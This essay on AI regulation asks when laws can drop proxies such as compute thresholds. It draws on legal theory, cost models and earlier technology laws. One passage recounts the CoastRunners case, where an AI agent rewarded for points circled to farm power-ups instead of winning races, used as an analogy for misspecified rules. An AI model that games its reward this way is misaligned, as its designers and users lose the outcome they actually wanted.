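# When AI rules can do without proxies such as compute thresholds

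## What a regulatory proxy is and why lawmakers are advised to avoid it

A regulatory proxy is a term or number that a rule uses in place of what lawmakers care about, because it is easier to check. For example, lawmakers set a minimum age for buying alcohol because they worry about immature drinkers, and a shopkeeper can check a date of birth but can't measure maturity. Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use proxies for danger. They apply to models whose developers used more than a set amount of computing power, or to companies with more than a set revenue. Some legal scholars consider proxies risky and advise lawmakers to avoid them where they can.

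Suppose a legislature wants AI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, for instance the ability to talk a novice through making a biological weapon. Testing is the duty: what the rule requires or forbids once it applies. The purpose is the harm that the legislature hopes to prevent (or, for other rules, the good it hopes to secure), in this case a great many deaths. That leaves the trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply to someone, and here the drafters have a real choice. The duty could fall on the developer of:

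- any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros (a compute threshold);
- any model that scores above a set level on a test of, say, laboratory know-how (a capability threshold);
- any model that poses a serious risk to public safety.

The risk wording is closest to the purpose and the hardest to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a September 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the options for laws about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, but generally can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists, and good tests of a general-purpose system are notoriously difficult to write. Risk is even harder to measure, but a risk trigger targets the law more precisely because it can leave out a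 highly capable model that is demonstrably low-risk.

This duty is also circular if a test result triggers it, because someone has to test the model to find out whether it must be tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article defending the compute trigger, proposes two stages to avoid this problem. Computing power determines which models go to evaluators, whose findings about actual risk then determine what developers may deploy.

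### From arithmetic to risk

A language model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model some text, the model predicts the next word fragment, and the program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers call this stage pretraining and usually follow it with further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the program strengthens behaviour that scores well.

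Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that European Union law presumes a model to pose "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, just above that total. The similar term FLOPS means the number of operations that hardware performs each second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps the two terms apart, and the distinction matters because a slow computer can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

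Lawmakers count the operations used to train a model because the count is informative about the model's capability, and the evidence for that link is fairly good. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites research on "scaling laws", which shows that model performance improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, find that training compute also correlates with risk, and they consider it the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likewise treat compute as a proxy for capability that can serve as a regulatory trigger.

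Capability, however, is itself only a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* calls compute "a proxy for a proxy" and warns that nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their original purpose. Compute can be a poor measure of capability because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes, pretraining compute now matters less than it did, relative to reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering. Risk also depends on how people use the model, not just on what it can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that training compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how models spread through the economy, and Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, object that small models can cause harm in sensitive settings.

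### Vehicles in the park

Much of the debate among legal philosophers about the words and purposes of rules goes back to an imaginary by-law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) supposed a rule against taking a vehicle into the public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are less clear. Hart called these debatable cases the penumbra of the word, around a core of settled meaning. He expected new ones to keep appearing: "Human invention and natural processes continually throw up such variants on the familiar."

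Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, questioned whether a rule's core cases are as easy as supposed. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples, because one can quibble over whether a truck that never moves is still a vehicle. In the example he prefers, a railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train is clearly asleep and so breaks the rule, but someone who spreads out bedding and lies awake until morning does not.

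The ban is overinclusive because it covers people it doesn't need to cover to serve its purpose, such as the dozing passenger. It is also underinclusive because it misses people it should cover for that purpose, such as the wakeful lodger. A rule's fit is how closely the cases it covers match the cases it should cover to serve its purpose.

How well a rule's wording fits depends on the rule's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an October 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI co-written by its director, Christoph Winter, considers several possible purposes for Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. If the sole aim is to spare visitors diesel fumes, "vehicle" is overinclusive, because many vehicles don't burn diesel. If the aim is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because most speakers are not inside a vehicle.

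A proxy can be useful even when it fits its purpose poorly. The paper takes its main example from Schauer's 1991 book *Playing by the Rules*, which compares "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". The speed limit forbids some safe driving above 55 miles per hour and allows some dangerous driving below it. But drivers can obey it by checking the speedometer, and two police officers with radar guns will agree about who broke it, though they might never agree about who was driving safely.

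A compute threshold is a proxy like the speed limit, but it relies on two guesses, that models trained with more compute are more capable and that more capable models are riskier. To illustrate with invented figures, since no good ones exist, suppose 90% of the models above the threshold are highly capable, and half of those pose the risk that worries the legislature, while none of the others do. Then 45% of the models above the threshold pose the risk, and the rule is overinclusive for the other 55%. These figures also leave out any dangerous models below the threshold, which checking the models above it won't reveal.

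### The case against proxies

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its title from AI safety research, where "specification" is the problem of defining an AI system's purpose so that it behaves as its designer really wants. Researchers distinguish the ideal specification, which would produce a system that fully matches those wishes, from the design specification, which the builders use to make the system. The revealed specification is the description that best matches what the finished system does.

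The paper's example is an AI agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They wanted the agent to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to program. They assumed that a boat collecting points would also finish the course quickly. Instead, the agent drove in tight circles, collecting the same power-ups repeatedly, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire. It scored much higher that way than by racing.

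A legal rule's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification, and its text, including the proxy, corresponds to the design specification. The revealed specification is the rule's effect once courts have interpreted it and officials have enforced it. A legal rule is misspecified when its proxy fails to serve its purpose. Misspecification differs from vagueness, since a precise proxy can also fail, as points did in CoastRunners. It is also a matter of degree, since the paper accepts that a well-specified rule may have to be somewhat over- or underinclusive. The paper doesn't specify how much is too much, which seems a real gap in the idea.

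The paper's evidence is half a dozen technology laws, from copyright to supercomputer exports, whose proxies went wrong. These cases show convincingly enough how proxies fail but not how often, because the paper selects them to illustrate failure and, as it concedes, makes no in-depth comparison with rules outside emerging technology. Its reasons for expecting trouble with AI are more general. Drafters who confidently make specific predictions about a technology tend to write rules that miss what happens instead, and drafters with only a vague idea of the harm tend to ban too much. Both errors are more likely with AI, because it changes quickly and even its developers understand poorly how their models work. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and Gailmard describe a similar problem, "regulatory misalignment", which they consider almost certain as long as governments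 lack good information about harms and risks. If they are right, removing the proxy will not be enough, because a regulator who knows too little to choose a good proxy may also know too little to recognise the danger.

Proxies can also fail because people respond to them. Goodhart's law, in a wording *Governing AI Agents* (2025) credits to Marilyn Strathern, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Companies may adjust their activities to avoid crossing a threshold. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that officials, too, may come to treat control of the proxy as an end in itself. Capability tests have the same problem. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a cycle in which evaluators replace each benchmark that stops being useful with a better one, and argues that they are treating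 a system-wide tendency as a series of separate faults.

The simplest remedy, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, is to use as few proxies as possible. It gives the example of section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which declares contracts and combinations in restraint of trade illegal. This is a direct rule, meaning that it is triggered by the harmful conduct or result itself. The paper advises lawmakers to consider dropping a proxy only where they can do so "without compromising the enforceability or effectiveness of a rule". For example, it favors the proxy "no vehicles in the park" over a direct rule against unreasonably annoying or endangering visitors, which would be harder to follow and would leave far more to enforcers' discretion. Where a proxy stays, the paper recommends stating the rule's purpose in its text and reviewing the rule often.

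The best-known American example of a proxy is the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites it as the flagship case of a compute threshold. The order required developers to report the results of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. It also contained a definition much closer to its purpose, covering models that perform well at tasks that "pose a serious risk to security", but the reporting duty depended on the number of operations until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that a metric of this kind was "almost certainly necessary" to put the scheme into operation, but it also predicts that any compute threshold, however well chosen, will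 probably become both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after it takes effect.

Other advisers disagree about how far rules should rely on compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The California report opposes using compute alone and says it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which calls for a way to pause AI development entirely, favors compute as the main trigger and considers evaluations insufficient for that role because some risks are still unknown.

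Much of this disagreement is about enforcement. Hardly anyone disputes that the underlying concern is danger rather than computing operations, or that operations are easier to count. The advice to drop a proxy where enforcement will not suffer is sensible, but legislators have to act on it before there is any enforcement to observe. They therefore need a way to tell, while drafting a rule, whether it will still work without a numerical threshold.

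## The trade-off between a close fit and cheap enforcement

Economists who study law have a method for making this choice when a rule is drafted. For each possible wording, they estimate the cost of covering people the rule shouldn't, the cost of missing people it should cover, and what everyone will spend working out whom it covers. They then pick the wording with the lowest total. Legislators often don't have the figures this method needs.

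Ehrlich and Posner gave an early account of these costs in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver loosely adapted their list of costs to the rules that government agencies write. His running example is the retirement of airline pilots.

### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver imagines a regulator who wants pilots to stop flying once the accidents they might cause, weighted by likelihood, would cost more than finding and training their replacements. The regulator could ground:

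- every commercial pilot who has turned 60;
- every commercial pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident;
- every commercial pilot who falls into one of the categories in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

The first was the rule in force in the United States when Diver wrote. He compares the three on transparency, accessibility and congruence. A rule is transparent if its words have settled meanings that everyone concerned accepts, and accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much trouble. Lawyers also call congruence "fit".

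The birthday rule is by far the most transparent, but it grounds many pilots who could safely go on flying and may let a few fly who shouldn't. The tables are objective and might sort pilots well, but they take a lot of work. The "unreasonable risk" version is short and almost repeats the regulator's aim. Applying it is much harder than its wording suggests, because a doctor who has to decide whether a pilot's risk is unreasonable may end up going through the same measurements that the tables list, without any guidance on how to weigh them.

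It may also fit its purpose less well than it seems. Two doctors can read "unreasonable" differently, so a rule that matches its purpose on paper may still ground the wrong pilots. Diver concludes that more transparency may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication", meaning that officials who had misread the right test would instead correctly apply a wrong one. He wrote about the misspecification of legal rules four decades before *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrowed the word from AI research.

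How transparent a phrase is also depends on who reads it. Diver notes that the first two rules would be equally clear if everybody in aviation already took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60". A phrase like "serious risk to public safety" in an AI law could likewise become clear if developers and regulators agreed on what it covers.

A compromise that keeps the birthday rule but exempts unusually fit pilots in their sixties requires the regulator to define "unusually fit", and every definition brings back one of the old problems. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A test of pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is exact but has little to do with flying. The tables are as laborious as before. Pilots will also keep asking for exemptions, and Diver expects handling their petitions to use many of the same resources as the risk rule would have. A proxy can therefore take much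 more work to enforce than it seemed it would when the legislature adopted it.

### An exact number can fit badly

Numerical precision is easy to confuse with a close fit to a rule's purpose, perhaps because an exact figure looks like a measurement. Diver's counterexample is a rule that bars anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from being a pilot. No one could misunderstand it, but it would do nothing for air safety. "Immorality is prohibited" has the reverse problem, since it matches its moral aim perfectly but no one could tell from it what to do.

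A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about as exact as the surname rule. How well it fits depends entirely on how closely training compute is linked to danger. A legislature could spend years defining which operations count and end up with a much more precise rule that still covers the wrong models just as often. It could also improve the fit without changing the number, for example by exempting models that only forecast the weather.

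### Deciding before people act or afterwards

Lawyers usually describe this as a choice between "rules" and "standards". *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines a rule as attaching a determinate legal result to one or more triggering facts, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive safely", leaves someone to judge the circumstances. Since "rule" usually means any legal requirement, "fixed rule" is a less confusing name for a rule in Korobkin's narrower sense.

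Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. Officials who write a rule do the research and decide what the law requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, a judge or agency does this after the conduct has happened. Rules therefore typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later.

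The better choice therefore depends on how often people will need to apply the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fixed rule costs $10 million to research and write and a standard costs $1 million. Working out what the law means for a particular model then costs a developer or official $50,000 each time under the fixed rule and $500,000 under the standard. The fixed rule saves $450,000 per application, which covers its extra $9 million after 20 applications. Drivers apply a speed limit many millions of times a day, so the cost of choosing the number hardly matters. For an event that happens once in a decade, settling every detail in advance would be wasteful.

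This argument doesn't clearly favor either a fixed rule or a standard for frontier AI. Only a few companies train such models, which favors a standard. But the law is applied each time a developer checks whether it is covered, even if it turns out not to be, and a clear number saves developers most of that work. The speed of the technology also favors a standard. If a threshold goes out of date each year and is applied only ten times a year, the legislature has to write a new one before the old one has saved enough work to justify writing it. Which approach is better depends mainly on how long a threshold stays useful.

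Kaplow adds that when people can cheaply find out what a fixed rule means for them, their conduct is more likely to reflect that rule than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. If a court decides in 2030 that a developer released a model unreasonably in 2027, the decision influenced that release only to the extent that the developer's lawyers anticipated it.

Kaplow stresses that timing is also separate from complexity. A fixed rule can be as simple as the pilots' birthday or as elaborate as the tables, and a judge applying a standard can weigh thirty factors or just one. People who say that standards fit better than rules are often comparing a simple fixed rule with a complicated standard. Some of the better fit then comes from extra detail that the fixed rule could have included. A badly fitting compute threshold is therefore a reason to find a better trigger, but it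 doesn't by itself show that officials should decide case by case.

### Adding up the costs

Diver sorts the consequences of a rule's wording into four groups: how far people comply, how many cases the rule wrongly covers or misses, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. For choosing a trigger, a rough sum based on the second and fourth groups goes a long way:

**total cost = (wrongly covered cases × cost of each) + (missed cases × cost of each) + cost of deciding whom the rule covers**

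In a hypothetical market of 100 AI models, 10 are dangerous. If a rule covers a safe model, its developer spends $3 million on needless precautions. If the rule misses a dangerous one, the expected harm is $50 million, which could reflect a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster.

The legislature first considers a proxy, such as a compute threshold, which costs $50,000 per model to check, or $5 million for all 100 models. The proxy wrongly covers 12 safe models, at a cost of $3 million each, and misses 2 dangerous ones, at a cost of $50 million each. The total in millions of dollars is 5 + 36 + 100 = 141.

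The alternative is to test every model for the danger itself. Suppose the test never makes a mistake but costs $2 million per model. The total cost is then $200 million, all of it for testing. The crude proxy costs $59 million less, even though it misclassifies 14 models.

Now suppose that developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, so that the proxy misses 4 of them even though the threshold and the accuracy of measurement haven't changed. The proxy's total rises to 36 + 200 + 5 = 241, and universal testing becomes the cheaper choice.

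A third option is to use the proxy as a filter and test only the models it flags. The proxy flags 20 models, the 12 safe ones and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Testing them costs $40 million and clears all the safe ones, which saves $36 million, so this option costs $4 million more than the proxy alone.

| Method | Total if the proxy misses 2 ($ million) | Total if the proxy misses 4 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
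| Proxy alone | 141 | 241 |
| Perfect test of every model | 200 | 200 |
| Proxy first, then a test of flagged models | 145 | 241 |

The second stage corrects the filter's false alarms but not its misses, so a two-stage scheme still needs a filter that misses very little, however good the second-stage test is.

Lowering the threshold is one way to get such a filter. With these figures, catching one more dangerous model saves $50 million, so it is worth wrongly covering up to 16 more safe ones. This has a limit, because the legislature could also drop the trigger and cover everybody. That would burden 90 safe models at a cost of $270 million, with no checking needed. A proxy that misses 5 dangerous models costs $291 million, more than having no trigger.

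The result is most sensitive to two assumptions, the cost of a missed model and the perfect accuracy of the test. Even if the proxy misses only 2 dangerous models, universal testing is cheaper once a miss costs more than $79.5 million, and people who worry about AI-assisted pandemics would put that cost far higher. But nobody has a perfect test. If the test overlooks just one of the ten dangerous models, universal testing costs $250 million, which is more than the proxy costs in either column of the table. A legislature that fears very large harms therefore has a strong reason to test models directly instead of relying on the proxy, provided that the test finds the dangerous ones.

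The sum leaves out the cost of writing the rule. It also treats the 100 models as fixed, although developers may redesign theirs to stay under the threshold, and it adds a company's wasted paperwork to a stranger's injury as if the same person bore both. Still, it shows which facts a legislature would need, and an argument about thresholds is incomplete if it includes only one of the three terms.

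### What an enforcer needs

A rule can have the lowest total on paper and still fail when someone tries to enforce it. People need fair notice, meaning they can find out what the law requires before they act. The regulator must be able to prove a violation. The law should also treat similar people alike, whichever official handles the case.

In the United States, fair notice is partly a constitutional requirement. Under the "void for vagueness" doctrine, courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors in effect choose whom to punish. Diver connects the doctrine with transparency and mentions a university's ban on "misconduct", which critics said gave students no clear guide to how to behave. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", has drawn the same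 complaint. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, a literal reading of the Act would make it a crime to look at social media at work. A federal appeals court rejected the broad reading, warning that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement."

A law can still survive a vagueness challenge without a numerical threshold. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to the criminal provisions of the Sherman Act, which bans restraints of trade without setting a threshold. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it upheld a village's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs. The Court accepted that business regulation can be less exact than other law, partly because businesses can look up the rules before they act, and it tolerated more vagueness where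 penalties are civil. An AI law that imposes civil duties on a few large companies with legal departments probably has more room for a phrase like "unreasonable risk" than a criminal law that applies to everyone. Diver points out that a highly detailed rule can be perfectly clear and fit its purpose perfectly, yet be too cumbersome to give readers fair warning.

Proof is the harder problem for direct rules about AI. A regulator can show that a company crossed a compute threshold with records of what hardware it used and for how long. Showing that a model posed an unreasonable risk before anything went wrong requires experts to estimate the chance of an event that has not happened, and the other side's experts will probably dispute the estimate. The developer also holds most of the evidence, including the model. A direct rule is therefore much easier to enforce if it comes with a duty to keep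 records and let outsiders examine them, but the law must then specify who has that duty, which again raises the question of what trigger to use.

Clear triggers promote equal treatment because they fix in advance who counts as similar, so the outcome doesn't depend on the individual official. But the equality may be shallow, since two companies that used the same computing power fall under the same duty even if one built a system with expert knowledge of weapons and the other a translation system. A vague rule could distinguish them, but it could also lead two inspectors to treat two translation systems differently.

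How much this matters depends on who enforces the rule. Diver observes that agencies with heavy caseloads tend to adopt the most transparent rules. Of four agencies whose penalties he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the clearest penalty standard. Having a large staff spread across the country, as tax authorities do, adds to the pressure to adopt clear rules, because headquarters can't watch every inspector. These pressures are weaker for a regulator that supervises a dozen AI developers from one office.

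He also finds that lawmakers write vaguer criteria for granting licenses than for forbidding conduct. Licensing officials try to predict how someone will behave, often in a complicated setting, and simple criteria make their predictions worse. If this is right, one AI law could sensibly use both precise and vague criteria. A numerical threshold could determine who must report to the regulator, because many companies have to answer that question themselves, while a broader test could determine whether a particular model is safe to release, because only a few specialists have to judge that.

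### Proxy crimes

Criminal lawyers have long argued about laws that punish an easily proved stand-in for the real wrong. In *Proxy Crimes*, Bystranowski and Mungan (2022) define such a crime as conduct that is harmless in itself and that the state punishes only to reduce the harm from some other activity. Their standard example is possessing burglary tools. They exclude drunk driving because driving over the alcohol limit is dangerous on average, even if some drivers manage it safely, whereas possessing burglary tools does no harm unless someone uses them to break in.

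They sort most proxy crimes by how the stand-in relates to the real offence:

- It may come beforehand and make the offence easier, as burglary tools do.
- It may come afterwards and help the offender profit or escape. Carrying more than $10,000 in cash across the US border without declaring it is a crime partly because criminals move their takings abroad.
- It may be the offence itself minus the part that is hard to prove. An official who accepts a gift commits a crime even if no prosecutor can show what the giver got in return.

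The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote about what he called presumed offences. He noted that English law made it a serious crime to remove the marks from shipwrecked goods, since a person who did so probably meant to steal them. Bentham thought legislators passed such laws because they didn't trust juries to draw the obvious conclusion.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose criticism Bystranowski and Mungan report, considers these offences illegitimate. He argues that if possession of the tools makes it practically certain that someone is a burglar, prosecutors can use it as evidence of burglary and don't need a separate crime. If it doesn't, the separate crime lets them avoid proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. How much this matters depends on what punishment is for. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*,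 finds that people who think punishment should be based on what offenders deserve have strong reasons to keep the standard of proof high, while those who judge punishment by its effects may sometimes want to relax it.

American courts have worried about the same thing. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), police searched a man's car on a tip and found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw and some knotted rope. The law banned possessing any tool that might reasonably be used to commit a crime, unless the owner could satisfactorily account for it. An appeals court reversed the conviction because such tools have so many lawful uses that owning them is weak evidence of criminal intent. It suggested that a presumption of guilt might be acceptable for things like opium, which people generally hold for illicit purposes. In effect, the court made the legality of the proxy depend on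 how closely possession tracked criminal intent.

Bystranowski and Mungan's defense of proxy crimes is economic, and it resembles the sum for the 100 models. Let γ be the share of people who are potential offenders and *s* the severity of the punishment for the proxy crime. *H(s)* is the average harm that a potential offender does if nobody stops them first, *p* is the extra chance that the police do stop them, *B(s)* is what innocent people lose by giving up the conduct, and *C* is the cost of enforcement and punishment. The net benefit of the proxy crime is then:

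**γ[*H*(0) − *H*(*s*)] + γ*pH*(*s*) − (1 − γ)*B*(*s*) − *C***

The first term is the harm that the threat of punishment deters, and the second is the harm that early arrests prevent. A proxy crime works well when it lets the police step in early, few innocent people engage in the conduct, and those who do can give it up without much loss. These conditions can conflict. A law against carrying any tool that could help a burglar gives the police more chances to prevent break-ins, but it also applies to plumbers. Limiting the law to a short list of specialist tools would exempt the plumbers, but it would also exempt a burglar who carries a screwdriver.

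The law on cash at the border fares better in their analysis because honest people who travel with large sums, and there are plenty of them, only have to fill in a form. A proxy with a mediocre fit may be good enough to trigger a declaration but far too crude to justify confiscating the money. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that confiscating all of the undeclared cash violated the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

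Most compute thresholds resemble the declaration. The law allows anyone to train a large model but requires those who do to report, test or take precautions, and penalizes them if they don't. Moore's objection has little force against a duty of this kind. It would have more force against a law that made it a crime to train any model above a certain size, because the developer of a large but harmless model would then be in the same position as the plumber with the crowbar. Some proposals to pause AI development might require such a law.

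Bystranowski and Mungan propose letting defendants escape conviction by showing that they were not pursuing the harm the law aims to prevent, with legislators setting how strong that proof must be. Something similar might work for the 100 models. Suppose that any developer above the threshold can pay $2 million for the perfect test and is exempt from the rule if its model passes. The 12 developers of safe models would each save $1 million, since the precautions cost $3 million, and the 8 with dangerous models would not take the test if they knew they would fail. The total falls to 24 + 100 + 5 = $129 million, less than for any of the other methods when the proxy misses 2. For a duty that costs only a few thousand dollars, such as filing a report, the test would not be worth buying.

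## What happened to proxies in earlier laws

Lawmakers have used proxies to govern new technologies for decades. A few fitted badly from the day the law passed. Others worked until someone built a product or weapon to avoid them, or until the technology changed so much that the proxy no longer tracked what the law was meant to control. More careful drafting could have prevented some of these failures. It is less clear whether officials could have enforced a direct rule instead, and the answer differs from case to case.

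### Wrong when written

In June 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. The law was meant to let companies run these cars on public roads under state supervision, with rules on safety, insurance and testing sites, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011). It applied to any "autonomous vehicle", which the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* defined as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS coordinates to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Artificial intelligence defined* (2011) defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings".

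Many ordinary cars already automated some of the driving. In *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, published two months before the law passed, Calo (2011) warned that automation is a matter of degree and that the legislators surely didn't intend to make the state test and certify a self-parking Lexus. The final law kept the wording, and a Stanford CIS (2011) post about it repeated Calo's objection.

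The duties on such a car would have been burdensome. Nevada's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) required an autonomous vehicle to have a certificate of compliance before a dealer could offer it for sale, and a separate device to save sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash. Its owner needed a special endorsement on their driver's license to use the autonomous mode. But the regulation excluded parking assistance, emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and similar systems, unless the car could also do all the driving without a person controlling or constantly monitoring it. The department had included a similar exclusion in its *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011) within four months of the law's passage, and it told carmakers that no feature then on sale was covered by the rules.

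Nevada's failure was therefore milder than it sounds. Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, also by Calo, is right that the original definition would have imposed "hefty obligations" on cars already on the market, but officials narrowed it before those obligations took effect. The legislature did the same in 2013, with a bill that carmakers explained to the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation (*Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation*, 2013). The new definition (Nevada Revised Statutes, *Autonomous technology defined*, 2014) excludes driver assistance unless a system, "alone or in combination with any other system", lets the car drive without a human controlling or monitoring it, so a carmaker can't avoid the law by building a driverless car out of exempt systems.

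The original definition listed components, so a driverless car that navigated without GPS might not have been covered. The later versions depend on who or what is driving. Since 2017, the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous Vehicles* has used levels 3 to 5 of a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions but may prompt a human to take over, and at level 5 it never needs a human driver. The department can adopt newer versions of the scale by regulation. The level is still a proxy, since a level 4 car may drive more safely than its owner. A direct rule against unsafe self-driving would have required someone to decide which cars were safe enough before they went on the road, and the department admitted in 2012 that it lacked the expertise to write technical safety standards.

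The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a compromise between record companies and electronics makers. Digital tape recorders could make copies of copies with almost no loss of sound quality, and record companies feared losing sales. The act required makers of digital recorders to pay a modest royalty and build in a system to block copies of copies. In return, copyright owners could not sue the makers, or consumers who copied music for their own use.

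These duties apply to a "digital audio recording device". The device must be able to copy a "digital musical recording", and making such copies must be the primary purpose of its recording function. A digital musical recording is an object, such as a compact disc of songs, that holds only sounds and material incidental to them. An object that also holds computer programs doesn't count, which excludes a computer's hard drive even if it holds the same songs.

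Diamond Multimedia's Rio was a portable music player that held MP3 files copied from a user's computer. Record companies sued under the Audio Home Recording Act and lost in the Ninth Circuit in June 1999 (*Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*), because the Rio copied from a hard drive. The trial court had worried that excluding hard drives would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since any device could avoid it by passing the music through a computer. The appeals court replied that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose.

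*The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls the exclusion bizarre and blames Congress for assuming that digital tape was the future. Congress did assume that, but it also had a political reason. As the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc.* (2020), Congress narrowed the wording after consulting the computer and telecommunications industries, and the computer industry would have fought a bill that covered computers. The primary-purpose test would probably have protected computers anyway, because people don't buy a general-purpose computer mainly to copy music. The "only sounds" requirement also excluded dedicated music devices. In the 2020 case, General Motors, Ford and others had sold cars that copied the owner's CDs onto a built-in hard drive. The court held that the Act didn't cover these devices because the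 drives held more than sounds.

Whether the Act failed depends partly on which purpose it is judged by. It brought musicians little payment for copying once copying moved to computers. But the Ninth Circuit considered its main purpose to be protecting personal use, and found the Rio entirely consistent with that. Covering the Rio would also have done little to stop serial copying. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the required system treated music without codes as an original, which people could copy freely. The Rio also couldn't transfer its files to another device.

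A direct rule against making copies of copies would have been nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody was going to inspect people's homes. Manufacturers were few and easy to find, so it made sense to regulate the device. The mistake was to define the device by what else was stored on the disk it copied from.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers too much. Congress wanted to punish hacking, and one of the triggers it chose was obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress passed the original Act in 1984, but the current wording of this provision dates from 1996, when computers were hardly new, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain why it is too broad.

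Laws against unauthorized computer access were difficult to apply because whoever runs a computer decides what is authorized. Read literally, they would make it a crime to look at social media at work when an employer forbids it, or to break a website's terms of service. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* estimates that hundreds of millions of Americans would then be committing crimes every week. Prosecutors charged several people on that reading before the courts narrowed the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who was allowed to search a license-plate database had not exceeded his authorized access by searching it in exchange for a bribe.

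A more direct rule looks more practical here than in the other cases. Other parts of the Act already punish computer fraud and damage, which prosecutors can prove with server logs and bank records. A law limited to such harms would miss an intruder who only read someone's private files, so Congress would still have needed something like a ban on getting past a password or other technical barrier. That ban would also be a proxy, but a website owner couldn't extend it by rewriting the terms of service.

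Broad wording can also help a law survive. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans distributing any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. Its drafters were thinking of "black boxes", physical gadgets like those that unscrambled cable television. Pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to the software and even to links to it, despite free-speech objections. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts this as a misspecified law because it banned more than Congress had intended. But if the purpose was to stop piracy, a ban limited to boxes would have been much worse, because it would have missed the software much as the Audio Home Recording Act missed the Rio.

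### Designed around

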